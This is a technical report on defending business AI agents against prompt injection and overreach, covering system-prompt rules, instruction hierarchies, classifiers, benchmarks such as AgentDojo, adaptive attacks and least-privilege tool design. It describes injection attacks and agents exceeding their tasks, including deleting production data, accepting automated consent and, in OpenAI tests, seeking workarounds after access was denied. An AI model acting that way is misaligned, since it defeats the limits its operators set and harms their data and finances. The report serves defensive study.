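SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues built, could stop an agent that exceeds its task without an attacker, but only with the right rules. It labels each tool, traces how information moves between tools and agents, and applies rules that block a call, ask the user or let the call run. At PocketOS, a rule triggered by untrusted text reaching a sensitive tool would not have applied, but one that asks the user before any deletion would have worked, provided the request passed through SEAgent and didn't go straight from a command line to Railway. The paper's protection tests consist of attacks, so they don't show how often SEAgent would stop an agent that takes a bad shortcut without being attacked.

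Approval has to come from someone who can refuse. GPT-6 Astra requested permission but sometimes accepted an automated answer as consent. Crane therefore wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent to a person by text message.

Railway recommends that agents use its MCP server, where tokens are short-lived and the user picks the projects an agent can reach. Both measures would have helped PocketOS. Abdelwahab goes too far when he adds that a predefined set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, because Tenable's travel agent used one of its three predefined tools to set the price of a trip to zero.

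## Can the model be relied on to refuse?

Many of the attacks described so far would have failed if the model had ignored the planted text or refused the request. Companies can make that more likely without changing their business software. They can write rules into the system prompt, the text that the host places before every user's request, and choose a model trained to rank instructions by source. They can also screen what the agent reads with a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that labels text as harmless or suspicious.

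The appeal of relying on the model to refuse is mostly practical. An accounts department can't rewrite the API of an ERP system it bought, and it may wait years for the vendor to offer finer permissions, but it can edit a system prompt in an afternoon. The next version of the model may also resist attacks better without any work by the company.

### Rules in the system prompt

The department might add a rule that the agent must never change bank details because of something written on an invoice. The host can also mark outside text so the model can tell it from the user's words. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines hardened system prompts with such marking, which it calls spotlighting. In one version, the host puts an unusual character between the words of each tool result, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions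 in text containing that character.

An ordinary program has separate inputs for different kinds of data. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent instead keeps the system prompt, the request and the tool results in one context, divided by separators. The model still processes the context as a single sequence, and planted text can imitate the trusted parts.

Rules in the system prompt can still help a lot. OpenAI's confirmation policy, for example, tells an agent when to stop and ask the user, such as before a purchase. OpenAI tested its models with and without the policy in simulated office applications, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent of cases. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions, improved only from 6.8 to 4.3 per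 cent, and its rate of leaking data didn't improve (4.3 per cent without the policy, 4.5 with it). A written rule can also fail completely, as it did when Tenable's travel agent ignored its instruction to check customers' identities.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a more lasting method. The developer's system prompt ranks highest, the user's request comes next, and text from tools ranks lowest. In some training examples, lower-ranked text conflicts with a higher instruction, and the model learns to answer as if the lower-ranked text weren't there. In others, the lower-ranked instructions fit the task, and the model learns to follow them. Without this second group, the model could learn to disregard everything it reads, which would make it useless for work such as paying invoices.

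Developers now generate many of the attacks for such training automatically. OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, writes injections, and the company trains its other models to resist them while still finishing the user's task. OpenAI reports that in a test against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't always train it better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH. They ran two published attack tools against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, retrained the model on each tool's successful attacks, and tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks they knew were weak spots.

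| Attack tool | Working attacks collected | Tasks hijacked after retraining, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 |

The larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the researchers' four set-ups. The researchers attribute this to attack tools, which tend to reuse a trick once it works, so the model trains on thousands of rewordings of a few ideas. The test is small, but it suggests that a vendor's count of attacks is not very informative unless the vendor also reports how many different techniques the attacks use.

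### Screening the input

A classifier reads an invoice before the agent does and scores how likely it is to contain an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, the host removes the document or raises an alarm. The company can add the classifier to an agent whose model it doesn't control, and the classifier has no tools that an attacker could misuse through planted text.

A classifier that screens for planted instructions has to find a few attacks among many genuine documents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company receives 100,000 invoices a year, of which ten contain planted instructions. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one genuine invoice in a hundred will raise about 1,000 false alarms and nine correct ones. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

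Removing a suspicious document also removes the data the agent needs. Help Net Security reports that under one attack on Qwen3-4B, the classifier PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' defence, but the agent it protected finished the user's task only 16.19 per cent of the time.

When a classifier misses an injection, it gives the agent no protection. Costello's planted ticket got through while ServiceNow's injection filter was on. A classifier that looks for instructions can also miss a false invoice total, which need not contain any.

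### AgentDojo

Much of this research uses AgentDojo, a test that Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich introduced in 2024. It simulates four environments: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. Each has working tools and a set of ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill that arrived as a file, with 97 tasks across the four. Each also has a set of goals for an attacker, such as sending money to a different account. AgentDojo pairs tasks with goals from the same environment to make 629 test cases. In each case, it places the attacker's text in data that the agent reads while doing the task. Code then checks the state of the environment to see whether the user, the attacker or both got what they wanted.

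The two main scores are benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks it, and the attack success rate. Both are needed because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. AgentDojo also measures how many of the user's tasks an agent completes while under attack. The agent protected by PromptGuard did very badly on this measure.

In 2024, the best models completed fewer than 66 per cent of the tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25 per cent of cases. Adding a detector cut the attack success rate to about 8 per cent. Developers have long since replaced those models. In the recent Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH experiment, ready-made attacks succeeded on AgentDojo less than 0.5 per cent of the time, on average, against two small models the researchers had hardened.

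A low score on ready-made attacks is a weak result, though. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on attacks and found that 14 used automated search to improve the injected text, while developers of defences still tested mainly against handwritten templates. Tests of the hardening method also included attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times, and these attackers exploited up to 10 per cent of the 40 known weak spots.

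### When the attacker adapts

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues studied this weakness on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get forbidden answers from a model). The defences included prompting methods such as spotlighting, specially trained models, and classifiers such as PromptGuard.

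The researchers adapted their attack to each defence. Each automated method proposed a text, ran it against the defended model, scored how close it came to succeeding, and used the score to write the next one. Some methods used the model's internal calculations to choose the changes, while others used reinforcement learning or had a language model revise the texts. People also competed for prizes by attacking the defences.

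In their original evaluations, most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero. Against the adapted attacks, the rate rose above 90 per cent for most of them. The original results could still be accurate, because those evaluations used attacks written before the defence existed, whereas a real attacker can study the defence first.

These experiments gave the attacker many attempts and feedback after each one. A supplier who plants text in an invoice normally sees neither a score nor the agent's reasoning. However, an attacker who can buy the same product can practise on their own copy, as Noma's researchers did when they questioned Agentforce to prepare ForcedLeak. The results are best read as a warning about what a patient attacker may achieve, not as an estimate of how often a company's agent will fail.

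### The newest models

Models have improved considerably since then. Many of the current figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs public competitions with cash prizes to collect attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse one of these competitions in a paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government testing institutes.

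The usual measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for several companies' models from Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports results on 1,810 selected attacks covering coding, tool use and computer use. The Gemini 4 figures come from Gray Swan's public tracker, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

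| Publication | Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| | Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, late 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |

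Figures from the three publications are not comparable, because the sets of attacks differ and OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, appears twice, with rates of 20.0 and 27.0 per cent. Comparisons within a publication show clear progress. Astra's rate is less than a third of its predecessor's, and Opus 5's is little more than a third of Opus 4.8's.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In tests of coding and computer use without the additional production safeguards, it also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. Resisting instructions in an outsider's text and refusing a user's harmful request are separate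 abilities, and a company with dishonest users needs a model that can do both.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test, from 2025, that used very strong attacks. With ten attempts, 33.6 per cent of attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5, and up to 92 per cent succeeded against rivals such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The drop to low single digits within a year is too large to attribute only to a change of test, but the tests differ too much to measure the improvement exactly.

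In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 per cent of indirect injections and Astra resisted 99.79 per cent. Failures therefore fell by a factor of about 18, compared with about three on Gray Swan's attacks. The internal test probably shows a larger improvement because it uses GPT-Red, the same attacking system OpenAI trains its models against.

The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. It also reports that safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.8 in a browser from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5 in Anthropic's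 own software. A company that builds its own agent around the same model may not get the same protection.

None of these tests reproduces the work of a real accounts department. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tries to get closer with long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider. PromptArmor is a security vendor, and its claim to have the only known benchmark that succeeds against Gemini 4 Carbon is inconsistent with the 2.5 per cent attack success rate Gray Swan reported for that model.

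### What repetition does to a small number

For planted leads, a one per cent chance of success per reading became about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success over a hundred independent readings. One per cent is realistic, since PYMNTS reports that rate for an Anthropic test in which the attacker combined several known techniques. Schneier on Security quotes 0.2 per cent for a single attempt against Opus 5. At that rate, reaching 63 per cent takes about 500 independent attempts, five times as many, which is still feasible through a public web form.

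The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that earlier failures reveal nothing about the next attempt. Published measurements show how far that holds:

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
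| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are all lower, and the gap is widest after many attempts. Differences between scenarios would produce this pattern. In the extreme case, an agent always gives way in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others. An attacker in a randomly chosen scenario then succeeds one per cent of the time, whether they make one attempt or a hundred.

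Even if the average across all scenarios looks reassuring, a company whose invoice workflow happens to be a weak one is exposed to an attack that succeeds on the first attempt and every time afterwards. The same text may also work at other companies that use the same model in the same way. Attempts also aren't independent if the attacker learns from each failure, which improves the chance of success on the next one.

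A measured rate of zero also doesn't prove that attacks will always fail. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Attackers don't choose at random, so the true rate may be higher than that.

Christodorescu and colleagues share Willison's worry about the one per cent of cases that a defence misses. They add that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a rule, although engineers can sometimes prove this for conventional software. They call provable defences based on a language model "challenging—perhaps impossible", and want reliable outside information to be used to correct the model's decisions.

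### An entitlement the model has never seen

Suppose a future model never follows planted text. The warehouse employee asks it for vendor 208's bank account in a request that contains no injection, and the agent's service account can read the record. A permission table in the ERP system determines whether the employee may see the account number, but neither the request nor the vendor record contains that table. The model can refuse everyone, answer everyone or guess from the employee's wording.

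The host could list the employee's permissions in the system prompt. That would help with simple cases, but the list has to be complete and current, and the host has to know who is typing. With BodySnatcher, the platform mistook the attacker for an administrator, so the listed permissions would have allowed the request. If the host has a current list and a verified identity, ordinary software can check the call against them and refuse it without relying on a model's judgement.

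Models also don't always stop when a system refuses them. OpenAI tested what its models do after a workplace system blocks them, for instance with an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 per cent. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off outside controls that would probably have stopped many of the attempts. Still, an agent that tries to get around a known limit in about one run in five can't be the only thing enforcing it.

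A robust model is still worth paying for. Unlike a permission table, it can flag a request to change bank details as unusual in an invoice, even when the clerk and the agent both have permission to change them. It also stops most of the simple attacks that anyone can copy from a published report.

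## Which tools and credentials should an agent be given?

A model can't misuse a tool that the host blocks, no matter how poorly the model resists attacks. A company chooses the accounts-payable agent's tools, and the accounts those tools use, before anyone types a request or sends an invoice. Surapani and colleagues name five levels at which the company can restrict these privileges. The table applies them to the request to pay invoice 4417.

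| Level | What the company limits | For invoice 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | which tools the model can call | the agent that pays invoices has no `update_vendor_bank` |
| Current step | whether a tool is available at this point in the task | `create_payment` becomes available only after `get_invoice` and `get_vendor` have returned |
| Parameters | the record, recipient, amount or query in a call | `create_payment` accepts only invoice 4417 |
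| Returned data | what the model gets to read | `get_vendor` returns the vendor's name and status, without the bank account |
| Delegation | what a sub-agent receives | a sub-agent that summarizes the remarks can call `get_invoice` and nothing else |

Limiting the returned data barely affects the department's work. The agent needs only vendor 208's status, because the ERP system fills in the bank account. A model that never receives the account number can't reveal it to the warehouse employee or put it in a web address for an outsider. Tenable's travel agent didn't need credit card numbers to summarize a booking either.

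Surapani and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which companies shorten an agent's list of tools but leave each remaining tool as powerful as before. Tenable's agent had only three actions, but one of them could set any price. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build agents, found that only nine of 35 participants reported controlling which data and tools their agents could reach.

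### Replacing a general query tool

`run_query`, which sends the ERP database any query the model writes, is too broad at several of these levels. Suppose the company opens its agent to suppliers, who log in to a portal and ask about their unpaid invoices. With `run_query`, the model would put the supplier's number into the query, and it could just as easily put in someone else's. A developer could replace it with a tool like this:

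```
def list_open_invoices(session):
    vendor = session.vendor_number   # from the login, not the model
    return read_only_db.query(
        "SELECT invoice_no, due_date, amount FROM invoices "
        "WHERE vendor_no = ? AND status = 'open'", [vendor])
```

The model gets a tool with no parameters. The developer wrote the query, so the model can't choose other tables or fields. The vendor number comes from the verified login, so the model can't enter 311. The tool's database account is read-only, which limits the damage if the code contains a mistake.

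Changes go through separate tools with their own credentials. A tool named `update_vendor_phone` can replace the general `update_vendor` for phone numbers, and its account needs write permission for only that field.

The host can't fix one vendor number in advance for a clerk, as it can for a supplier, because the clerk may pay hundreds of vendors. But the department can replace `create_payment` with a `pay_invoice` tool whose only parameter is the invoice number. Ordinary code then uses the number the clerk typed, 4417, to look up the vendor and the amount in the invoice record. The model no longer copies either value, so a misleading remark can't lead it to alter them.

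| Change | Earlier case it would have stopped | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes the query | the query for every vendor's bank account | misuse the records that the fixed query returns |
| The host sets the record number | Tenable's request for reservations 23 to 25, and the query for accounts in SalesBleed | mislead the agent about that one record |
| Each update tool changes one field | Tenable's free holiday, and the unblocking of vendor 212 | supply a wrong value for that field |
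| Reading tools use a read-only account | the deletion of Lemkin's production data at Replit | steal data that the account can read |
| Code looks up the amount | a payment of 18,400 euros because of a remark on the invoice | put a false amount in the invoice itself |

If the host had restricted the lookup tool in SalesBleed to the one lead the employee asked about, the planted text could have exposed only the record that contained it, which the attacker had written. However, an employee who wanted to compare two leads would then need another tool.

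Narrow tools protect data only if the agent has no other way to reach it. PocketOS's coding agent could search files and send its own web requests, so it was able to use a token that nobody had meant to give it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) recommends combining least privilege with an isolated environment that keeps the agent away from production systems and credentials.

### Two steps that make a fraud

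Segregation of duties is the accounting rule that no single person or program may perform two steps that together permit fraud, such as changing a vendor's bank details and releasing a payment. If an agent can do both, one misleading remark on a genuine invoice can be enough to divert a payment. For example, the agent might replace the bank account on file for vendor 208 and then pay 1,840 euros for invoice 4417 into the new account. Because the vendor, invoice and amount are all correct, the company may not notice until the real supplier asks for its money.

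Giving `update_vendor_bank` to a vendor-maintenance agent and `create_payment` to a payment agent keeps the remark on the invoice from changing the account, because the agent that reads it can't edit bank details. It doesn't stop an attacker from sending a false letter to the maintenance agent, which then enters the new bank details. The next time vendor 208 sends a genuine invoice, the payment agent pays the attacker. This attack requires no messages between the agents, and each agent uses only its own tool.

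Changing a vendor's bank details and releasing a payment both use the same vendor record, even if the company assigns them to separate agents. An employee releasing a payment can notice that the bank account changed recently and call the vendor. A payment agent won't do this unless the company adds an independent check, such as a rule that holds payments for a few days after a change.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to search for such combinations before deployment. The paper reports a single agent that holds both halves of a pair as a separate problem, and mainly looks for groups of agents that could combine their permissions:

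1. The company arranges its resources in a tree of divisions and departments, and lists what each agent may read and write.
2. It finds agents that meet, because one can write a record that the other can read or because they can exchange messages. Parisel counts messages as influence in both directions, since an agent that receives a task also sends back results, which may carry planted text.
3. It keeps the meetings between agents whose permissions lie far enough apart in the tree.
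4. It flags a pair if their connection joins an approval to the access that the approval unlocks, or joins areas that the company wants to keep separate.

The distance between two resources is

*d* = *F* ÷ 2²ᴰ⁺¹

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources (0 for the whole company, 1 for a division, and so on) and *F* is a factor from 1 to 2 for how sensitive they are.

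In the paper's example, a finance agent can write wire transfers and add entries to a signing queue. An engineering agent reads that queue and the manifest of a software release, which an entry in the queue can unlock. Finance and engineering belong to the same division, so *D* is 1. With a sensitivity factor of 1.75, the distance is 1.75 ÷ 8, or about 0.219, exactly the threshold Parisel chose. Each agent stays within the example's limit of 0.5 on a single agent's reach, but the method flags them as a pair. It also flags an agent that requests a release and writes the evidence a second agent uses to decide on that request.

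With the same settings, the method would miss the bank details fraud. Vendor records and payments both belong to finance, at depth 2, so their distance is at most 2 ÷ 32, or 0.0625. Parisel intends the threshold to find links between distant parts of a company, and leaves what happens at a shared record to ordinary controls. A lower threshold would catch the pair but would also flag many more harmless pairs for the company to review. The method has so far run only on an invented company. A flagged pair is a reason to look closer, but it isn't evidence that anyone could carry out the fraud.

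If accountants already know which two actions must not be combined, a simpler search is enough. The company lists the agents that can perform each action, then checks whether an agent on one list can write anything that reaches an agent on the other.

### Permissions fixed at deployment

Most companies fix an agent's permissions when they deploy it. An administrator approves the permissions once, and an auditor can read them later. But the permissions have to cover every task the agent might receive, so they are too broad for nearly all of those tasks. If a company caps payments at 500 dollars and a user asks the agent to pay 100, the agent can still pay 499. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish a company's general limits from what a user has authorized for one task.

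Fixed permissions are often set by a role, such as "support assistant". Surapani and colleagues find roles easy to administer but too coarse for individual calls, because the right permissions depend on the user, the customer and the state of the ticket. Rules based on such attributes are more precise if the attributes are reliable. For example, a rule that checks the purpose of a call is unreliable if the purpose is supplied by the agent's own model, which the rule is meant to control.

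Large platforms mostly offer fixed settings of this kind. According to Surapani and colleagues, Amazon's Bedrock Agents let a company permit or forbid groups of actions. Google's Vertex AI Agent Builder ties a credential with limited scopes to each tool, and Microsoft's Azure can give the agent's software its own identity and role. None of these settings takes earlier calls into account, so the same rules apply to sending an email whether or not the agent has just read a confidential file.

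In business software such as ServiceNow and Copilot Studio, the main access setting is often whose permissions the agent uses. This setting limits which records a call can reach, but it doesn't restrict the call to the records the task needs. Tool developers still have to narrow each tool's parameters and the data it returns.

### Permissions for each step

Several research systems recalculate an agent's permissions while it works. One is *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and Giloni, 2026). Before deployment, it reconstructs each tool's interface from its code and records of past runs instead of relying on its description. This could help with tools like Tenable's "update item", which could also write prices. During a task, AgenTRIM filters the available tools at every step and validates each call. Betser and colleagues report that it substantially reduced successful attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark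 while the agent still did its tasks well.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes risk-aware causal gating, which hides dangerous tools until the task needs them and someone has authorized their use. Each tool has a written contract that states what must be true before the tool runs, what it changes, and how risky it is. The host looks for the best route from the current state to the user's goal and shows the model only the next tools on that route. A risky tool stays hidden until a trusted step has recorded the authorization. In the clerk's case, `create_payment` might appear only after the clerk has confirmed the payment, and a remark on the invoice couldn't count as confirmation.

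When a host hides a tool's description from a model, it also has to reject every call to that tool, because the model may still call it by a name it has seen elsewhere.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 100 simulated tools, with a program in place of a model. The program obeyed every planted instruction if it could call the required tool.

| Tools the agent could call | Planted instructions that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
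|---|---|---|
| all of them | 100% | 100% |
| the ten best keyword matches | 100% | 100% |
| every tool that could run in the current state | 75% | 100% |
| the next tools needed for the goal, whatever their risk | 25% | 100% |
| risk-aware gating, low risk penalty | 0% | 89% |
| risk-aware gating, default risk penalty | 0% | 100% |

The zeros are true almost by definition, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. The 25 per cent reflects the test's design, because 20 of the 80 attacked tasks had a dangerous shortcut. Seven real language models produced the same 25 per cent without the risk gate and zero with it. The software forced a tool choice on the models that supported this, which may explain why their results were identical.

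The host scores each route by adding its number of steps to the risk of its tools multiplied by a penalty, then picks the route with the lowest score. A highly risky tool has a risk of 4. With a penalty of 0.5, a one-step shortcut through such a tool scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, while a route of four harmless steps scores 4. The host therefore picks the shortcut and gets stuck because nobody has authorized it. At this setting, half of the tasks that needed a risky action failed. With the default penalty of 2, the shortcut scores 9, so the host takes the longer route.

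The gate relies on an accurate record of authorizations. When the researchers let planted text write to that record, attacks again succeeded 25 per cent of the time. Their benchmark also treats reading an email as establishing approval to delete it, which a company would probably consider too permissive. The method doesn't check parameter values either, so the agent could still enter the wrong amount after the clerk has confirmed a payment. Iyer and Babu say the most important gap in their evidence is the lack of a test on an independent benchmark.

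A lighter approach is to label each tool with its level of privilege, such as "administer, 8/10", and let the model choose. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) studies this approach in cases where several tools would work. Labels might help when an agent chooses an administrator's tool by default, but the agent can ignore them if it is following planted text.

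### Permissions derived from the request

PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, goes further and derives the permitted parameter values from the user's words. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both the card company and the bank receive it.
2. A language model at the bank translates the text into a short program. It has no access to outside data, so text planted in a web page can't reach it. Ordinary code then works out the call the bank should expect, which is a payment to the card company of the balance divided by four.
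3. The agent asks the card company for the balance. The company returns 1,200 dollars with a digital signature.
4. The bank checks the signature and calculates 300 dollars. It accepts a payment of that amount to the card company, and asks the user about any other amount or recipient.

The permission ends with the task. For invoice 4417, an ERP system with PAuth could check the payment against the amount and vendor in the invoice record. A remark couldn't change either value, but a false figure in the amount field could still lead to a wrong payment, because PAuth assumes that each service correctly reports the data it is responsible for.

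Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing a value, using an unnecessary tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls to ask the user. All 100 tasks ran without a question to the user when they stated every detail, compared with 71 when they kept their original wording.

The researchers created these calls by altering correct ones, so the test doesn't show the effect of an attacker influencing the wording of the task itself. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated request may lead to broader permissions than the user intended. PAuth also needs the receiving service, or a trusted intermediary in front of it, to take part and read the user's request. The translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 US cents per task, depending on the model.

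### Unclear requests

The other 29 tasks either referred to details stored elsewhere, such as in a file, or didn't specify them fully. One user wanted the agent to update next month's rent payment but didn't give the new amount. Another wanted a colleague added to "the necessary channels" on Slack. The researchers filled in 1,200 for the rent and named two channels, which gave PAuth specific values to enforce.

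An ordinary access token grants overly broad permissions even when a request is perfectly clear, so ambiguity is a separate problem. But a company that wants to derive permissions from requests has to solve both. If a clerk types "pay what we owe vendor 208", that may include an invoice that isn't due until next month, or one that the company disputes, or it may not. Each reading gives a different set of permitted calls. A system that always takes the narrowest reading will interrupt the clerk often, while one that takes the broadest will permit payments the clerk didn't want.

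Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent restate the task with the missing details and ask the user to confirm it. When a request refers to an address in a file, the agent can look up the address, insert it in the restated task and highlight it. This works if the user reads the restated task carefully, because a misled agent may have inserted the attacker's address. For routine work, the company can avoid the problem with a form in which the clerk selects the invoices.

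The department can get some of the benefit of task permissions without translating any requests. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating a new agent for each task, giving it only the data that task needs, and discarding the agent afterwards. If the department starts a new agent for every invoice, text planted in invoice 4417 can't influence the payment of invoice 4418.

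### What narrow permissions cost

Unlike narrow tools, `run_query` lets an agent answer questions that no developer planned for. Each new narrow tool also needs a query, a description, tests and someone to maintain it when the ERP database changes. Surapani and colleagues also recommend that the company review an agent's permissions whenever it adds or changes a tool, because a calendar assistant that gains access to email poses a different risk.

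Long tool lists also take up space in the model's input. In Iyer and Babu's simulation, describing all 100 tools at every step took about 22 times as much text as describing only the tools their gate let through. With real models, the gate's risk rules increased the text used per task by 17 per cent, because the agent sometimes had to obtain an authorization first.

Restrictions can also remove the flexibility that made a company want an agent. Some developers in *The Perils of Agency* reduced risk by limiting their agents' autonomy, and one described the result as a "predefined workflow". This may matter little for invoice payments, since the steps hardly vary.

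Refusing legitimate work is the more serious problem, because staff find ways around the controls. Zhang, Su and colleagues warn that people tend not to adopt overly burdensome controls, or switch them off. Surapani and colleagues expect heavy procedures to drive employees to build unregistered agents with shared keys, which would leave the company worse off than an official tool with slightly too much access. They want tests of least privilege to measure wrongly refused calls, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

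A department with limited time should narrow the tools that change data before the tools that only read it. Accounts payable, for example, makes only a few kinds of change, such as issuing payments and updating bank details or vendor status, so a handful of narrow tools can cover them. Its staff ask far more kinds of question, so a somewhat broader reading tool is tolerable if the account it uses can't see bank details or change anything.

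## How should each call be checked before it runs?

Even with narrow tools, an accounts-payable agent must be able to make payments. When the model proposes `create_payment` with the values 4417, 208 and 1,840, other software must decide whether to run that call. A capability gate can't decide this, because it only controls which tools the agent can call. Per-call authorization is the decision, made before a call runs, whether to allow that specific call with its parameter values. It happens at a policy enforcement point, a component that every call must pass through and that can refuse calls. The component applies a policy, a set of rules that ordinary software can evaluate without using a model.

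### What three frameworks do by default

Most developers use a framework that reads the model's tool calls and runs them, rather than writing an agent's loop themselves. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three such products in June 2026: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three had a capability gate by default, but none had a check that decides on the concrete parameter values and refuses the call when in doubt.

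LangChain looks up the tool the model named, usually checks that the parameters have the right form, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that LangChain calls each time a tool is used, but the return values of these functions don't stop the tool call. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and doesn't treat the attempt as a security event. Stripe's toolkit lets a company choose which actions an agent can take and restrict the API key it uses. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplied.

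Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed tool call in place of a misled model's output. The call changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system.

The audit covers the frameworks' default behavior, and a developer can add a check to any of them. Mellafe Zuvic describes the gap as a design choice that leaves authorization to the company, not as a vulnerability. He didn't examine the server that Stripe runs itself, which may check more. The frameworks' makers can't know which vendors a company pays, so it's reasonable that they don't write the rule themselves, but they could block a payment tool from running until the developer has supplied one.

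The default matters more for cheaper models. In a related test by the same researcher, attackers disguised an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. Fifteen flagship models attempted the action in 18.9 per cent of cases on average, and twelve cheaper models in 60.3 per cent. Companies are likely to choose cheaper models for high-volume work such as processing invoices.

### One payment through five stages

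Mellafe Zuvic also built a control called ScopeGate, which checks each call in five stages. Suppose the policy for `create_payment` lists the company's verified vendors, sets a limit of 10,000 euros, and requires an idempotency key. This key identifies one payment, so the payment service can recognize a repeated request.

| Stage | What the call must satisfy | Example of a call it refuses |
|---|---|---|
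| Scope | the policy lists the tool | a call to a payment tool that nobody has reviewed |
| Authorization | each restricted value is on its list | a payment to vendor 950, which the company has never verified |
| Money ceiling | the amount is an ordinary number from 0 to 10,000 | a payment of 18,400 euros |
| Idempotency | the host has supplied a key | a payment with no key, which the service couldn't recognize if it came twice |
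| Default deny | the call has passed every stage without an error | a call with malformed values that make the check fail |

The clerk's payment passes all five checks. `create_payment` is in the policy, vendor 208 is on the list, 1,840 is below the ceiling, and the host has attached a key.

ScopeGate's third stage now accepts an amount only if it is a finite number within the range. This rule fixes a mistake in an earlier prototype, which refused an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling. The prototype let a payment through when the amount was "not a number", a special value in programs for which every such comparison is false.

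A payment of 8,140 euros to vendor 208 would also pass, even though the invoice is for 1,840. ScopeGate compares each value with its own list or range and doesn't check whether the values belong together. It would also allow a payment to vendor 208 after someone had replaced the bank account on file.

For this reason, Mellafe Zuvic insists that nothing in the policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly. An accounts department could break this rule without noticing. If its vendor-maintenance agent can add vendors to the ERP system, and ScopeGate takes its list of verified vendors from that system, a false letter that leads this agent to add a vendor also expands what the other agent may do.

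### What the small samples allow

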